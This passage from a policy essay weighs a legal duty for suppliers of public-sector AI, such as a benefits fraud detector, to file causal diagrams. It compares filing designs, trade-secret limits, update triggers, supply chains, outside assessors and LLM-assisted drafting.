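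The requirement probably explains much of the increase, but officials also gave public bodies practical help and set a deadline. According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March of that year. Nobody outside government can say how many tools they had missed. New York City has a similar problem. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to declare the AI they use.

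More records don't necessarily mean accurate ones. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes the British records as self-declared, without review or verification. A named senior official in each organisation is responsible for keeping them accurate and up to date. Australia made AI transparency statements compulsory for government bodies in February 2025. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many were hard to find or uninformative.

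Canada's rule for updating impact assessments would suit causal diagrams. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments must review and update their published assessments on a schedule and after changes to a system's functions or scope. A department could still argue that retraining a fraud detector on new findings changes neither its functions nor its scope.

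### Effects on writers and readers

Documentation might do some good even if few people read it. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed forms of AI documentation and 22 studies of how people use such documents. It identifies four possible benefits: documentation can inform people about a system, help teams work together, make developers think about ethics and encourage better working habits. For example, an engineer who had to diagram the benefits system might call the agency to ask why people leave boxes blank, and discover the language problem before anyone filed anything.

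The evidence for these benefits is mixed. Only eight of the 37 proposals included evidence from use in practice. The studies describe staff who had too little time or incentive to write, teams that communicated badly, people who couldn't act on ethical concerns, and forms that didn't fit their daily work. Companies also find it hard to reconstruct past decisions. A supplier that drew its diagram only after selling the system might have forgotten why it chose the objective, and changing that objective would be expensive.

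In *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova asked 19 lawyers and people from civil society groups to read real documents from technology companies, such as model cards and system cards. One reader noticed that Facebook's description of Instagram's feed explained only some of the feed's rules, and suspected that the company had picked harmless ones. She wanted the full list so she could work out which rules might hurt whom. A complete list of direct effects would meet that request better than a model card does.

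Other complaints would remain. Participants thought companies published documents about their more respectable models and kept quiet about the risky ones. They expected company lawyers to resist admitting in writing that a product could cause harm. One lawyer wanted to know "what policy choices are embedded in seemingly technical decisions". A causal diagram would show that the benefits system maximises recorded fraud, but not who chose that objective or what alternatives they rejected.

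Several participants doubted that disclosure changes anything. One lawyer read a list of limitations so serious that she thought the company shouldn't be selling the product, but the company was selling it anyway. Another participant said that seeing information in front of her could make her care about it less. These are opinions, not measured effects, and most participants were American. But some people refused to take part because Microsoft ran the study, so the sample may well have been friendlier to the industry than usual.

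### Four ways to file the same facts

A regulator could ask the supplier of the fraud detector for prose answers, a table, a small diagram with tests, or a full structural causal model, which gives a function for each variable.

| Design | Cost | Ease of reading | Room for omission | Trade secrets | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose answers | Low | Easy, but suppliers are hard to compare | Large | Safe, because answers can be vague | Changes are hard to spot |
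| Table of objective, inputs, outputs and retraining path | Low | Easiest for looking up a fact | Medium: empty cells are obvious, missing causes are not | Reveals the inputs | Software can compare versions |
| Small diagram, the same table and a named test for each arrow | Medium, or high if someone runs every test | Good while the diagram stays small | Smaller, if the supplier must also defend important missing arrows | Reveals inputs and suspected signs of fraud | Needs news from the agency as well as the supplier |
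| Full structural causal model | Very high | Specialists only | Medium: it can lack the same variables, and some functions will be guesses | Reveals the scoring rule | Needs revision after every retraining |

Prose suits facts that a diagram can't show, such as the reasons for choosing an objective. But a supplier can answer every question in prose without saying much, as Weibo did in China.

A *table* would be a large improvement at little cost. The supplier knows its objective, its forty inputs, the form of the score and the data it uses for retraining, and could probably fill in the table in a day or two. A procurement officer could see at once that the objective is "fraud recorded this year". But the table would not record what causes each input.

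The *small diagram* adds those causes and asks how the supplier knows about them. Part of the filing might look like this:

| Claim | Basis | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday → selection | List of fields the model receives | Change the weekday in copies of 1,000 claims |
| Thoroughness of local office → recorded fraud | Interviews with investigators | A central team rechecks a random sample from every office |
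| Recorded fraud → objective | Training code | An assessor reads the code |
| No arrow from first language to actual fraud | None yet | A central team checks random claims in each language group |

Naming a test costs much less than running it, and even the entry "none yet" is useful because it marks an unsupported claim. The one-year diagram has twelve arrows. The supplier can test only four without help: the three that run into selection and the one into the objective. The agency would have to help test six others, and the last two, from ethnic origin to neighbourhood and to first language, require population statistics. Most of the cost of testing would therefore fall on the agency, which the filing is meant to help, and it should plan for this before it signs the contract.

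The supplier doesn't know enough to file a reliable *structural causal model*. Seven of the ten variables in the one-year diagram have causes, and the model must specify each of the seven as a function of its causes. The supplier knows only two of these functions exactly, the scoring rule with its cut-off and the formula for the objective. It would have to estimate how first language and fraud affect blank boxes, although nobody observes actual fraud directly. A court might need such a model to decide whether a particular claimant would have escaped investigation. In a routine filing, the precise numbers would make guesses look more reliable than they are.

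Winecoff and Bogen describe trade-offs that also apply here. A standard form makes suppliers easier to compare but may miss features specific to one system, and too much detail overwhelms readers. The small diagram with its table and tests seems worth the extra work for a system that affects people's income, but the table alone would be enough for software that sorts the agency's post.

### Secrets and updates

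None of the first three designs reveals the numbers a model has learned, but they could still help fraudsters avoid detection. Britain's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows information to be withheld if it could prejudice law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process. Information about a fraud detector could qualify on all three grounds, so a supplier and its customer could between them withhold almost everything of interest.

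The usual compromise is to give the regulator a full version and the public a shorter one. This is simple for a table, but to shorten a diagram the supplier would have to merge variables, which can hide the path that matters. If the public version combined first language and blank boxes into "how the claimant completed the form", a campaigner could no longer see that language affects selection. The regulator should therefore approve each merge, and could show the full version to a few caseworkers and claimants' representatives who agree to keep it confidential.

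Maintaining a public version alongside the full one also takes more work. Winecoff and Bogen note that documents written for different readers serve those readers better but are harder to maintain. Software could reduce the work by producing the public version from the full one.

The diagram itself would need fewer updates than one might expect. If the supplier retrains the model each January on the same fields and with the same objective, the arrows may well stay the same, while accuracy figures and any structural causal model would go out of date. These changes should lead to a new version:

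- The supplier adds or drops an input, or changes the objective.
- The supplier changes how it selects or discards old findings before retraining.
- The agency changes the claim form, the investigators' screen or the way it divides work among offices.
- A test contradicts an arrow or a claim that there is none.

The supplier may never hear about the third kind of change, so the contract should oblige the agency to report it.

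### Who draws the diagram when the supplier doesn't know the use

The supplier of the fraud detector built it for benefit claims, so it can draft most of the diagram, but the developer of the general-purpose language model behind a caseworkers' assistant cannot. If the agency starts using the assistant's summaries to decide which claims need a closer look, even the small firm that built the assistant may not know that the summaries affect investigations.

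New York's law puts the duty only on the last organisation in the chain, the employer, although most employers lease their hiring tools. Wright and colleagues point out that usually neither the employer nor its auditor can access the vendor's training data or see how its software works. An agency with sole responsibility for a causal diagram would face the same problem.

Each organisation should describe the part it controls. The developer would state what it trained the model to maximise at each stage, and whether it trains later models on customers' conversations. The small firm would list the instructions, filters and databases it added to the model, and any further training it did. The agency would describe what caseworkers do with a summary and how their actions change later records.

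The agency should file the combined diagram, because the agency is the only one of the three organisations that decides how staff use the assistant. It could pay the small firm to draft the diagram. Each arrow should be labelled with the organisation that vouches for it, so that an official who doubts the arrow knows whom to ask.

The risky arrows are those that cross from one organisation to another. For example, caseworkers might correct the assistant's summaries, and the small firm might pass the corrections to the developer to "improve the service". The agency may not know about this, and the developer may not know that the corrections came from benefit claims. Each could honestly leave the feedback loop out of its part of the diagram. The agency should therefore ask both companies in writing where every correction goes.

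Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download and may never deal with the people who use it. If the model card doesn't give the training objective, a small firm that builds on the model should enter "unknown" rather than guess. An agency that receives several such entries learns that the firm lacks information about the model in its product.

### Sending people instead of asking for paper

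A regulator could also skip the diagram and send assessors to inspect the system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which outside assessors interview the people who lead, build and use a system, inspect its data and results, and grade the process and the outcome against good practice. The researchers tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a large company and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and report that it found problems specific to each system. They ran the trials themselves and interviewed only six outside experts, so they rightly call the evidence early.

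Two AI companies have recently given outside evaluators much more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

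An assessor with this kind of access at the benefits supplier could learn more than any filing would show. She could read the training code to find out what the system really maximises, and spot an input that the supplier had left out of its diagram. But she would also have to visit the agency to check the arrows that depend on claimants and investigators.

Staffing is another difficulty. Anthropic's arrangement uses six specialists for one company, while British public bodies have published records of 125 algorithmic tools. No government could assign six people to each tool. Access also mainly helps the assessors who have it. A council member can't question the supplier about code that only an assessor has seen, especially if the company has redacted the assessor's report.

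The terms on which auditors get access matter as much as the requirement to grant it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that New York requires audits but doesn't specify how auditors access the system or what evidence they collect. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed on the conditions with them. A law could instead let the regulator choose the assessor and decide on redactions.

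Assessors would also work faster with a diagram, because they could go straight to the claims marked "none yet" or to an arrow that a caseworker had disputed. A regulator could ask every supplier of a serious system for a filing, then send people to inspect a random sample of the systems and any that had drawn complaints.

### Drafting and checking with language models

Language models could lower the cost of a filing. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) uses them to write model cards, and *AI Transparency Atlas* describes an automated system for evaluating finished cards. But a causal diagram, unlike a model card, also needs facts about the people around the model.

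A language model with access to the supplier's code could probably list the inputs, find the objective and trace how findings get into the next training set. People do these tedious jobs badly, judging by how often specialists miscounted the arrows in published diagrams. But the code contains nothing about the overworked office that enters claims with gaps. The model might suggest such a cause from general knowledge, but it would also suggest many that don't apply, and someone at the agency would have to work out which ones do.

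A language model can check a diagram more thoroughly than a busy official can. For the one-year diagram, it can suggest why each of the 33 unconnected pairs might need an arrow, and a caseworker could then reject most of these suggestions in an hour. But if the supplier and the regulator use the same model, a variable left out of the draft, such as claimants' first language, may also be missed in the review.

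Researchers could measure this cheaply by testing language models on the planted faults proposed for the experiment with officials. Until someone does, a regulator shouldn't accept "our AI reviewed it" as a test of an arrow.

Automatic drafting could also remove a benefit of the duty, if writing the diagram helps by making an engineer think about the agency's claimants. A supplier could sign a generated diagram without anyone having done that thinking.

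### Arguments over a duty

A good argument for a duty, rather than leaving the matter to the market, is that a supplier can ignore a small agency's questions but not a regulator's. The British register suggests that compulsion greatly increases the number of documents. A filing also commits the supplier to its claims. If the supplier has stated that scores don't influence investigators and a trial shows that they do, the agency can demand a correction or its money back.

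Opponents can answer that the British figures show how many records exist, not whether they are accurate, and that New York's reviewers missed most of the faults in much simpler documents. This is the most serious objection to a duty to file diagrams, and better notation won't resolve it. Named tests help only if the regulator has staff who run some of them, so a government that won't pay for those staff should not impose the duty.

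A related objection is that the same money would do more good elsewhere. Checking a few hundred random claims each year produces evidence about missed fraud that no diagram contains. An agency that could afford only one should choose the random checks. But a diagram can show an agency that it needs those checks, and drawing a diagram costs far less than investigating several hundred claims.

Some opponents worry that a minister could defend a bad system by pointing out that its supplier had filed a diagram. Readers in Kawakami and colleagues' study similarly feared that companies use thin documentation to release risky products. A regulator can reduce the risk of false comfort by printing "supplier's claims, not verified" on every untested filing, though a minister determined to defend the system would omit that label when citing the diagram.

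A supplier that draws an arrow from ethnic origin to selection creates evidence for anyone who wants to sue it, so its legal department will want the arrow removed. The law could bar courts from treating an arrow alone as proof of discrimination and reserve the heaviest fines for suppliers that knowingly leave one out. Claimants could still use the diagram to decide what to test, and sue based on the results.
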